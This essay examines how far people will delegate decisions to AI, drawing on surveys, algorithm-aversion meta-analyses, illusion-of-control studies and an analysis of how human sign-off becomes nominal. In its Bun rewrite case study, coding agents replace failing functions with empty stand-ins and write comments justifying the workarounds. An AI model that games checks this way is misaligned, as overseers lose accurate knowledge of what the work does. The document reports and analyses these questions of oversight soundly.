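An older survey, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), had a similar result. It collected about 1,000 answers on 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to breaking up with a partner. Trust was the factor most closely related to how much people would delegate. Finding a task fun or meaningful, or wanting to master it, was not significantly related to delegation once Lubars and Tan corrected for testing many factors at once.

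This seems to count against the argument that needs restrain delegation, since worry about a less fulfilling life is the closest thing to a psychological need in Wheeler and colleagues' regression. But the comparison probably understates the effect of needs. Asking people whether they trust an AI agent to complete a task "for you" is close to asking whether they want it to. A man who thinks he ought to write his own wedding speech may well say he doesn't trust a machine to write it, even if he doesn't doubt it would write well. The regression also controls for how much respondents wanted AI to take the lead, which could absorb part of the effect of any wish to stay in charge.

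The figure for fulfilment is also an average over all 45 tasks, including some, such as writing a packing list, that don't affect how fulfilled people feel. If each person cares deeply about doing only two or three of the tasks, the average link will be weak even if the link for those tasks is strong. Wheeler and colleagues didn't test whether the link was stronger in some areas than in others.

Their finding about identity shows less than it appears to, because they asked about the results of a task rather than about doing it. A keen cook's long-term well-being may depend on cooking dinner but not on the dinner itself. They did ask how people felt about performing each task, but left the answers out of the regression. They also asked people who wanted little or no automation for their reasons, with "I enjoy doing this task myself" among the options. They do not report those answers, which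 would be more useful here than anything in the regression.

All these links are correlations, so we can't infer from them what would happen if trust rose. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI. About 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and 54% used a language model at least daily, so the general public would probably hand over less.

### Few people ask for the last word

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority over the important steps. One respondent wanted an AI system to find suitable times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This is execution with approval in the household example.

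Yet respondents rarely asked for this explicitly. Those who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify, only 8.8% asked to review, approve, choose or overrule. By comparison, 66.2% asked for help or suggestions and 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task, with some asking for both.

The true demand for authority is almost certainly higher than 8.8%. People leave out what they take for granted, just as someone ordering a taxi doesn't mention wanting to choose the destination. Those who asked for suggestions presumably meant to choose among them. People who wanted no AI at all, who may care most about control, never saw the question. Still, the answers are weak evidence that people generally insist on the final say. Someone who doesn't think to ask for a veto might also not notice when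 a product lacks one. This matters because the restraining argument depends on people noticing what they lose.

Respondents' ratings of collaboration don't settle this either. They averaged 3.24 out of 5, but the question was how much collaboration the task would need to succeed. A person could answer "a lot" only because she expects the machine to make mistakes.

### What workers would hand over

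In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to do tasks from their own jobs. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 tasks. Before answering, workers had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. Even so, 46.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3. Few averages were near either end of the scale, with 7.1% of tasks at 4 or more and 6.2% at 2 or less.

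In 69.4% of the answers that were at least moderately favourable to automating a task, workers said it would free their time for higher-value work. This fits the argument that psychological needs promote delegation, because these workers want to hand over one task to do more of another.

The best-known result from this survey seems to suggest the opposite. Shao and colleagues used a "Human Agency Scale" from H1, where AI handles the task alone, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level than AI experts thought necessary, which Shao and colleagues interpret as a preference for more human agency. But they had asked workers how much collaboration would be needed to complete the task effectively, so a high answer might reflect a wish to stay involved, a low opinion of AI or a better knowledge of the job than the experts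 had. Workers and experts agreed on 26.9% of tasks. On the remaining quarter, workers saw less need for a human than the experts did, which is hard to reconcile with a general urge to keep control.

The workers also spoke about how they imagined using AI in their daily work, and 28.0% of them expressed fears or other negative feelings. Within that group, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23.0% feared for their jobs and 16.3% thought it lacked human qualities. The last category includes worries about losing creative control and the wish to keep making decisions. About 5% of all the workers raised concerns in that category, compared with about 13% who doubted AI's accuracy or reliability. These figures count only the concerns that workers raised unprompted, and the workers were judging the systems of early 2025.

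### A human or an algorithm?

Psychologists have studied a related reluctance for longer, called algorithm aversion, which is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), where they found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still outperformed a human. The opposite tendency is algorithm appreciation. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

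Later work has found both. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews some of this work and reports that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several likely causes of aversion, such as ethical worries about high-risk decisions and a low tolerance for a machine's mistakes.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a better idea of how large the aversion is. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 comparisons between AI and humans, covering 119,358 people. On average, people accepted AI slightly less than humans, by 0.15 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging a human would give a higher rating than one judging an AI about 54% of the time. Individual results varied widely, from 2.04 standard deviations against AI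 to 1.53 in its favor.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 comparisons from two decades and found a similar average of −0.21. Aversion to AI had shrunk over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, especially when people judged how well AI performs. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management.

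*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, proposes that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment. Their meta-analysis of more than 160 studies fitted this pattern. In their examples, reported in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating when an artist painted a picture, but not for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, although AI does at least as well as people at the last two tasks.

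The studies in these meta-analyses compare AI with another human, not with doing the task oneself, so they are easy to misapply to the question of delegation. A patient who insists on a human dermatologist has still let somebody else make the diagnosis. She may reject the machine because she fears it will overlook what is unusual about her. If machines became better than doctors at noticing such things, she might switch without giving up any control she had before. Similarly, zero aversion to AI would mean only that people were as ready to delegate to a machine as to a person, not that they were ready to let machines decide everything.

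### Activities that people identify with

People should most want to do an activity themselves when it is part of their identity. *Man Versus Machine* (2018), by Eugina Leung, Gabriele Paolacci and Stefano Puntoni, reports six studies of automation in activities such as cooking, driving, fishing and cycling. People who identified strongly with an activity resisted automated features that made it harder to credit the result to themselves. By this account, a keen baker might welcome a machine that weighs the flour but not want one that makes the whole loaf.

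Shao and colleagues found something similar in paid work. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks, compared with 46.1% overall. Many welcomed help with the tedious parts of the job but objected to having AI create the content. One who used AI for research said, "But I create my design by myself." Across all occupations, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, though the link was modest (rank correlation −0.28). It was slightly stronger than the link with fear of losing the job (−0.22). Artists also have reason to fear for their incomes, so the 17.1% doesn't reflect only attachment to the craft.

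Racing drivers are an extreme case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an opinion column, says Formula 1 drivers complain that AI now helps determine how their engines deploy power at critical moments. Some feel less in control of their cars than they would like. It's hard to say how much of this comes from pride in driving and how much from practical concern that the system may get things wrong.

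People who use the machine can still feel a sense of loss. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Charlotte Kobiella and others, in which young professionals said they felt less accomplishment when ChatGPT took away the challenge and authorship of their work.

Better machines probably wouldn't remove this kind of resistance. A keen baker can take even less credit for a machine's perfect loaf than for its mediocre one. But the resistance covers only what a person identifies with, which for most people is a small part of what they do. The most consequential decisions, such as how to run pensions and hospitals, often fall outside it, so people could still leave those to machines.

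### How much reluctance would better machines remove?

Better machines would persuade people who refuse because they doubt the machine's competence, but not people who want to do the task themselves. No survey clearly separates these groups. Wheeler and colleagues told respondents to imagine that the AI could do the whole task but didn't tell them to assume it would do it well, so respondents could still have doubted its competence.

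Li and colleagues estimated the effects of individual features of an AI system while holding others constant. Acceptance was 0.475 standard deviations higher when people considered the AI more capable than humans at the task, and 0.335 standard deviations lower when the AI acted on its own instead of giving advice. The second figure supports the idea that people want to keep decisions even from capable machines. Li and colleagues suggest that an AI that acts may threaten people's sense of autonomy and competence. But ordinary caution alone would make people prefer an adviser, because they can ignore bad advice, while a system that acts may do damage before anyone notices.

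On these estimates, the gain from superior capability is larger than the loss from letting the machine act. This result rests on only 21 of the 287 comparisons, so the margin is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the surveys. In those, doubts about AI were more strongly linked to reluctance than worries about fulfilment were, and workers mentioned those doubts more often than the wish to keep deciding. Most of today's stated reluctance therefore seems to depend on what people think of the machines, although nobody has measured that share directly.

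People also distrust machines for reasons other than competence. Lubars and Tan asked separately whether people trusted an AI agent's ability and whether they trusted it to protect their interests and share their values. Both kinds of trust were closely related to willingness to delegate. Engineers can improve a machine's ability without changing whose interests it serves, and a very capable machine that works for somebody else is more worrying than a less capable one. Fear of losing one's job also grows as machines improve. Some reluctance to delegate could therefore persist despite great technical progress, for reasons unrelated to any need to decide.

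Surveys of the public are hard to interpret for the same reason. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a Pew Research Center report, found that Americans want more control over how AI is used, and that 53% expect AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expect it to improve it. When Pew surveyed both AI experts and the public in 2024, the experts were much more enthusiastic about AI, but they too wanted more control. This suggests that people want control for reasons beyond doubt about whether the technology works. But control over AI could mean making one's own decisions, being able to switch a feature off, or having a government that restrains technology companies. Only the first would limit delegation much.

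The experiments on the control premium are better evidence that some reluctance would remain. Participants in London knew each algorithm's success rate and still kept many decisions that they would have done better to delegate. A useful next study would combine the two methods by asking people about real tasks, such as choosing a school or a treatment, while raising the machine's stated success rate until it was nearly perfect. People who still refused to delegate would have some reason other than the machine's competence.

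### What people say and what they do

People's stated views of AI have been a poor guide to whether they use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 40% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. More also expected harm than benefit to their own lives. Yet 49% had used an AI chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. These findings can be consistent, since someone can think cars have spoiled her city and still drive to work. But a forecast of chatbot use based on people's opinions of AI would probably have been too low.

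People can also use AI less than they say they want to. Shao and colleagues compared workers' ratings of how much they wanted automation with records of how the chatbot Claude was used in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of its use. Those workers may not have known what the chatbot could do, or it may not yet have done what they needed.

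Rewards also seem to change people's answers. In Li and colleagues' data, acceptance of AI was 0.36 standard deviations higher when participants could gain something extra, usually for performing well or accurately. Most surveys offer no such reward, and respondents lose nothing by saying they would rather do a task themselves. However, after adjusting for differences between studies, Li and colleagues found that people's choices showed less acceptance of AI than their stated attitudes did. Only seven of the 287 comparisons came from real-world settings, so neither result is much evidence of what people do at home or at work.

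Stated preferences are probably most useful for predicting the order in which people will hand decisions to machines. For example, people will probably let machines book their flights before they let them manage their friendships. Stated preferences are much less useful for predicting where delegation will stop, because respondents are judging the machines they know, and Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted more automation of tasks for which they had already used AI.

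People who answer surveys about automation often aren't the ones who decide whether to automate. In an example from MIT Sloan, a recruiter may see résumé sorting as an impersonal task that AI does better than people, while applicants consider it very personal and dislike having AI do it. If the recruiter buys the software, it will sort the applicants' résumés regardless of their survey answers.

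## How little control is enough to satisfy people?

A recruiter who buys software to sort résumés can usually still change the shortlist before she approves it. If that is enough to make her feel in charge, her wish for control won't stop the software from determining who gets an interview. The control premium experiments gave people all-or-nothing choices, so they mostly don't show whether this much control is enough, but other researchers have offered people partial control.

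### Small adjustments

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. More accurate forecasts earned more money. Before starting, participants chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

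In the first experiment, 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the researchers varied how far participants could move the forecasts.

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
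| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

An adjustment of two percentiles can correct little of the error in a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles, and it could change a participant's bonus by ten cents at most. So the hope of earning more probably doesn't explain the rise from 47% to 68% in the share of people who chose the model. Participants who could move forecasts by two percentiles moved them by only 1.33 on average. But Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test a limit smaller than two percentiles, and about three in ten people turned down the model even when they could adjust it.

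A third experiment suggests that having a little control can make people more willing to give up the rest. In the first round, some participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied, and people limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom. Everyone then chose a method for the second round. Among people who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to follow the model without any changes, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. Part of this difference may be because the second group hadn't made any forecasts themselves and so hadn't seen how inaccurate their own judgement was.

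Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the basic comparison with 157 German students who forecast share prices. Among students with no influence over the forecasting program, 44% chose to use it, compared with 69% of those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to €5. A third group could decide once, in advance, how the program should take account of market sentiment, and 58% of them chose it. With only about 50 people in each group, the rise from 44% to 58% could easily be due to chance.

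The machine in these experiments produced one number at a time, which is easy to adjust. An AI agent that plans a holiday makes many connected choices, so changing the flight may mean changing the hotel booking too. Designers might therefore find it harder to offer a small adjustment that satisfies people, or they might find it easier because people can ask an agent for changes in ordinary language.

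### The illusion of control

The best-known evidence that people are content with a feeling of control is older and weaker. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her main experiments. In one, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. The experimenter let 27 of them choose a ticket and handed one to each of the other 26. When asked later what they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. In another experiment, participants learned their ticket's three numbers either over several days or all at once, and could then swap it for a ticket with better odds. Of those who had learned the numbers gradually, 64% kept their ticket, compared with 32% of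 the rest.

Langer thought that choice, involvement, competition and familiarity lead people to treat chance as if it were skill. The claim about choice has not held up well. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. In the first experiment, people who picked their own lottery numbers rated their chances at 5.49 out of 9, and people given random numbers rated theirs at 5.45. In some later experiments, a minority thought the box they had chosen was likelier to contain a prize, but they had favoured that box beforehand. Klusowski and colleagues suggest that Langer's office workers may simply have liked the football player pictured on their ticket, or expected to regret selling a winner.

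In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the box test on 3,064 people. Of those who chose a box, 22.0% gave the boxes unequal odds, as did 22.2% of those who had a box picked for them. General superstition predicted these mistakes much better than choosing did.

Clark and Wohl still defend part of Langer's account. They point out that choice was only one of her four factors, and that people who play their children's birthdays in the lottery already believe those numbers are special. A related finding was replicated when *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022) repeated an experiment by Langer and Roth online. Participants who had more wins early in a series of coin tosses thought they were better at predicting the tosses, although the effect was smaller than in the original. Someone whose first few corrections to an AI system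 happen to turn out well might become overconfident in the same way.

People can also feel better for having a control that does nothing. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air rich in carbon dioxide, which can cause severe anxiety. The patients panicked less when they had a dial that supposedly reduced the carbon dioxide, although the dial didn't work. Some slot machines similarly have a button that stops the reels after the machine has determined the result.

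In the panic experiment, the patients believed the dial gave them control because the researchers had misled them. Klusowski and colleagues told participants the truth, and most of them believed it. People therefore don't seem to invent control readily, but they can take comfort in control that somebody else falsely tells them they have. The owner of an AI system usually has to take the supplier's word for what its settings do.

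### How approval becomes nominal

Suppose a hotel chain installs an AI system that proposes purchases, and the manager who approves all purchases must still sign off on each one. She keeps all the formal authority, but real authority can pass to the system in several steps.

The system first selects the options. It compares 40 towel suppliers and shows her three. She chooses freely among them, but the supplier she would have liked best may be one of the other 37.

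It also frames the trade-offs. If the summary begins with the saving and mentions at the end that one supplier has had trouble with its unions, she will probably give the saving more weight than if the order were reversed. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which chooses the options and how they are framed can acquire real authority even while managers still sign off its proposals.

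Park adds that some of this authority belongs to the company that trained the system. The "behavioural feasible set" is the range of recommendations a system can produce given its training. A manager can change her instructions to get a different recommendation within this range, but she can't extend the range. Park measures how far a system's behaviour can move from its default using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the system recommends one of two options with probability *p* by default, making it favour the other requires a movement of at least

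½ ln[1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))].

This is 0.51 when *p* is 0.9 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99, so a system with a strong default is much harder to move than one with a mild preference.

Park tested how often pressure changes a language model's decisions by giving four models 20 business dilemmas. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either halt production or continue and monitor it. Park asked each question 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a looming bankruptcy. Where a model favoured the more cautious or principled option under neutral wording, Park counted how often pressure made it switch to favouring the other. OpenAI's model switched in 15 of 60 cases and Anthropic's in one of 60. Meta's Llama switched in 20 of 30 cases before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but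 in only five of 57 afterwards.

These results show how models respond to pressure, but they don't measure people's reactions. The pressure was always towards profit or survival, and many people would be glad that a food company couldn't pressure its software into continuing production. Park also used small models and short prompts. But a manager with good reasons to want a different recommendation might meet the same resistance, and she could easily mistake it for evidence that the system is right.

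The system can also set the pace of decisions. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says humans are too slow to react to events in algorithmic trading. Buying towels is less urgent, but if supplier quotes expire within the hour and the next proposal is already waiting, the manager may have no time to make a phone call.

Finally, she refuses fewer and fewer proposals. Most are good, so checking them feels like wasted effort, and each refusal means more work for her. John Havens, who worked on ethical standards for AI at the engineering body IEEE, warned in the same article that people stop paying attention to a system that works 99% of the time and struggle to refocus when it fails.

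Reviewers overrule machines at very different rates. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, describes software that sorted jobseekers into groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, reviews studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

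Effort probably explains much of the difference. A doctor who dismisses an alert can carry on with what she was doing, whereas an official who changes a jobseeker's group has to form her own judgement and perhaps defend it. Someone who dismisses nearly every alert may have stopped reading them, so even a high rate of overruling doesn't show that people are thinking about each case.

### Two hundred proposals a day

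Suppose the hotel manager receives 200 proposals in an eight-hour day, an average of one every two minutes and 24 seconds. A thorough check takes 15 minutes. If she checks 30 proposals thoroughly, she has half an hour left for the other 170, or about 11 seconds each.

Let's say that 2% of the proposals are bad, so she gets four a day. A thorough check catches a bad proposal 80% of the time and a glance catches it 10% of the time. If she picks the 30 at random, she catches on average

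4 × (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1) = 0.82

bad proposals a day and signs the other 3.18. Over 250 working days, she approves about 800 purchases that she would have refused if she had understood them. She works hard all day, and nothing happens without her signature.

Better software makes her job duller. If only 0.2% of proposals are bad, she catches one about every 12 working days, even with perfect attention. The hotels are better off because far fewer bad purchases go through. But she may well decide that thorough checks aren't worth the trouble, and then the purchases would be almost the same without her.

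The system could flag 30 proposals for her to check. If those include three of the four bad ones, she catches 2.5 a day (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1), about three times as many as before. But the system now also decides what she looks at closely, and a bad proposal it fails to flag gets only a ten-second glance. She would keep more real authority by writing the rule herself, for example by checking every new supplier and every order above £10,000.

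A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a reviewer's control is nominal. If 2% of a machine's proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer would refuse only 2%. To know whether her control is real, we need to know which proposals she refuses.

### Directing a machine without choosing each step

People can stop making the detailed decisions and still be in control. In Conn's article, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene gives the example of a robot that walks on legs. The person directing it doesn't decide where each foot lands, and is happy to leave that to the machine as long as its steps don't conflict with a higher-level command. The person is still in charge because they choose the destination, even though the robot makes many more decisions.

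The hotel manager might likewise have more control if she approved no purchases. She could set a budget, rule out certain suppliers and use the time she now spends on 200 signatures to find out what the system is doing by investigating a few purchases in depth.

But the robot is an easy case, because the person can see where it is going and stop it with little effort. Greene worries about more open-ended machines, and asks how one can "delegate anything without delegating everything". A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that he mustn't break the law or spend all the company's money on it. High-level commands rely on many such unstated assumptions, and a person has real control over a machine only if it acts on them or she can tell when it doesn't.

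People may also find it less satisfying to direct how a program works than to make small adjustments to its answers. In the share price experiment, students who could influence how the program worked were somewhat less willing to use it than those who could alter its answers, although the groups were small. If this is generally true, people may prefer a product that lets them tweak each answer over one that lets them set its aims, even when setting the aims would give them more real control.

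Control in name only doesn't always satisfy people, however. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a low battery or strong wind. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions on a screen. For some participants, an AI system had greyed out all but one, two or four of the actions. When only one action remained, it was always the right one, except in the last emergency, where every action led to a crash.

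People who could select only the one action the machine chose made better decisions, but they felt less autonomous than everyone else. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. In the first emergency, people with one action felt less autonomous than people with six by an estimated 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, and by the ninth the gap had grown to 0.88.

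Faas and colleagues measured autonomy partly by asking whether people felt so restricted by the available actions that they could hardly make their own decisions. Someone with only one available action could agree because it was true, without minding the restriction. The lower ratings for meaningfulness are better evidence that people minded, although they reported enjoying the task about as much as the others did.

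The experiment also suggests an easy way for designers to avoid the problem. People with two actions felt about as autonomous as people with six, so offering one alternative to the machine's choice may be enough. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that a little control made a large difference, and adding more had little further effect.

Real workers may be harder to satisfy than people who oversee a drone for 40 minutes. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and others of loan officers whose main job had become typing information into an AI system and passing on its decision to applicants. Some began to manipulate the information they entered to influence the result, evidently because they noticed that they had lost their authority.

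### Testing for real control

People can feel in charge when they aren't, so asking them is a poor way to find out whether they have control. Three tests are better, and a person with real control should pass all of them.

The first is whether she can detect a bad decision. Her employer could mix deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones and count how many she stops. The hotel manager would stop about one in five if she picked her 30 checks at random. This test also works for high-level command. Someone who only sets the budget could pass it if she occasionally investigated and found that the system had begun to favour one supplier.

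She must also be able to reverse the decision. A towel order is easy to cancel on Monday but much harder to reverse once the towels are in 60 hotels and the old supplier has closed its factory. The chain could test this by having her undo a few decisions a week or a month later and recording what it cost. If she can reverse each purchase but not the overall pattern, she has little control over what matters most.

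The last test is whether she can cope with the consequences of refusing. She may know that a proposal is bad and be allowed to reject it, but if each rejection takes half an hour to justify, she loses time for two thorough checks. If the chain has dismissed its other buyers, she may also have to find the towels herself. The chain could test this by switching the system off for a week to see whether the hotels still get what they need, or by looking at what happened to the last few people who refused. Where the law requires a human to oversee a system, these tests would reveal more than a record of signatures.

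## Can the wish for mastery lead people to delegate more?

People who want something done can learn to do it or find someone who already does it well. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term proxy control for when people get what they want by having a more capable agent act for them. Patients rely on it when they choose a surgeon, as do small investors when they choose a fund manager.

Proxy control appeals to ambitious people as much as to lazy ones. A chef who wants to run an excellent restaurant hires an accountant, and the more she cares about the restaurant, the less time she wants to spend on tax forms. Her wish for mastery in one area leads her to delegate in another. If a machine could also plan the menus and order the fish, the same wish might lead her to delegate those tasks too, depending on whether her goal is the quality of the restaurant or her own skill at running it.

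In *Self-Efficacy* (1997), Bandura warned that people who use proxy control are only as secure as their proxy's competence, power and goodwill allow, and that they miss chances to build their own skills. AI systems are quickly becoming more competent, but their goodwill depends partly on the company that supplies them. The company could raise its prices, withdraw the model or train it to favour certain fish merchants. The chef can change her accountant fairly easily, but if only a few companies sell good AI systems, she may have no better supplier to switch to. These are good reasons for caution, but the harms are uncertain and mostly come later, while delegating frees up the chef's mornings immediately.

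Some people also enjoy giving orders. Adam Smith, lecturing in Glasgow in 1762–63, argued that a democracy of slaveholders would never abolish slavery, because men love domination and take pleasure in "having every[thing] done by their express orders" rather than having to bargain with people they look down on. Bartling and colleagues quote this passage as an early statement of the idea that people value decision rights for their own sake. But Smith's slaveholder also leaves nearly all the work to others. His love of command gives him a reason to want more servants, and it would presumably give him a reason to want more machines, which take orders without bargaining.

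The word "express" implies that the slaveholder still decides what he wants done. He might get little pleasure from a machine that ran the estate before he had thought of anything to ask for. So a love of command should lead people to have machines carry out their decisions while they keep giving the orders. This limits delegation only a little, because orders can be very broad. A man who tells a machine to make his estate profitable has given an express order, but the machine then makes almost every later decision. Part of the pleasure Smith describes also comes from ruling over people, and commanding a machine may not provide that part.

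### One engineer and 64 agents

A software project from May 2026 shows how much work one person can now direct. Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to move it to Rust, a language that rules out many of the memory errors that kept occurring in Bun. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is describing his own employer's product.

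Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed or added anything else. He says he would never have done that, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time.

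His account is detailed enough to show who decided what.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to rewrite Bun, and in which language | Sumner |
| Whether to convert everything at once or in stages | Sumner |
| How closely to follow the old design | Sumner |
| How to translate common patterns from Zig | Sumner and Claude, in about three hours of discussion |
| How long each piece of data should stay in memory | Agents, with other agents reviewing and Sumner reading the result |
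| How to write each line and fix each error | Agents |
| Whether a piece of code had faults | Mostly other agents, which had instructions to look for them |
| When to change the agents' instructions | Sumner |
| When to merge the new code into the main project | Sumner |

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the process and left the code to the agents. At one point, the agents began substituting empty stand-ins for functions that wouldn't compile, and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

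Sumner read a lot of the new code, but he can't have read all of it. The change added just over a million lines, and at five seconds a line, reading them would take about 175 eight-hour days. His confidence came largely from Bun's existing tests, which ran almost 1.4 million checks on one of the platforms. The tests worked with either language, and he made sure that the agents hadn't skipped any. The rewrite introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. He also credits the new version with fixing 128 older bugs.

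Outsiders can check some of this. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found signs in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was already using the new Bun. Others disliked the whole project. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026), a blog post from the week of the merge, calls the code "AI slop" and says Bun has lost most of the public's trust.

The case fits quite well with the argument that psychological needs promote delegation. Sumner was excited by Zig in 2021 partly because it offered low-level control, so he seems like someone who would want to write the code himself. But he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes, and he let agents write a million lines to get rid of them. He also kept the decisions that shaped the project for himself, and he could use the tests to catch bad work.

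But he had the unusual advantage of having ported a similar program by hand five years earlier, which is how he knew to convert everything at once. Someone who had only ever directed agents might not have made as good a choice. People are also more likely to publish an account of a project like this when it succeeds.

### Time for other things

Delegation can also free up the time people need to develop themselves. In the American survey by Shao and colleagues, workers often gave freeing up time as their reason for wanting automation. Someone with two jobs and housework to do would find it hard to pursue self-actualisation in Maslow's sense. A doctor who lets software write her notes, for example, could spend the evening learning the cello.

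Delegating work to AI leaves people more time to master a skill only if they can keep the time it saves. *Dual pathways of generative AI use* cites research in which working with AI reduced the pressure on employees, who then took on additional responsibilities. According to a literature review, *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, AI may leave more room for creative thinking by shortening routine work such as drafting and searching, but it may also lead employers to expect more output. Similarly, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan showed in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that washing machines and vacuum cleaners did little to shorten American housewives' working hours, because standards of cleanliness rose and other people stopped sharing the work.

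If the doctor's hospital fills her evening with more patients, she loses the free time that made her delegate. But she probably won't go back to writing her own notes, because she now has even less time for them, and she may look for something else to hand over. So the hope of free time can keep people delegating even when they never get it, at least until they stop expecting it.

### Credit for the result

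People also compete for status, and those who judge them mostly see results. Suppose a historian publishes six good papers a year with the help of AI agents while her colleague writes two on his own. She will probably be promoted first. Even if he loves archives and dislikes software, he now has a reason to use agents too. Once everyone in the department publishes six papers, nobody ranks higher than before, but anyone who goes back to two will fall behind. Unlike the doctor's wish for a free evening, the wish for status has no natural point at which everybody has enough.

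The wish for mastery can lead people to delegate more only where their audience rewards results and doesn't mind how they get them. A chess player gets no credit for moves that a computer suggested, and tournaments ban such help. Opinion at work is still unsettled. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people judged colleagues who used AI to be lazier and less competent. However, managers who often used AI themselves tended to prefer job candidates who did the same. If that holds more widely, the penalty will shrink as more managers use AI. Until then, people have a reason to hide their delegation, which in most office jobs is easier than giving it up.

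There is little direct evidence that rivalry makes people delegate more. In a laboratory experiment on creative work with AI, Atzori, Corazzini and Maggian found that incentive schemes had only limited effects on how people used it. This is weak evidence against the idea that higher rewards increase delegation, because payment from an experimenter is a poor proxy for reputation among colleagues. Participants who owned more books used AI less, perhaps because some take pride in their own writing, or perhaps only because they find writing easier.

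### Does delegated work feel like an achievement?

Status and free time can motivate people who feel no pride in what their machines produce. The need for competence is different, because it is partly a need to feel effective. Suppose a programmer gets one unit of satisfaction from each project that she completes by herself, and a share *d* of that from each project that agents complete under her direction. If directing agents lets her finish *n* projects in the time that one used to take, she gets more satisfaction from directing whenever

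*nd* > 1.

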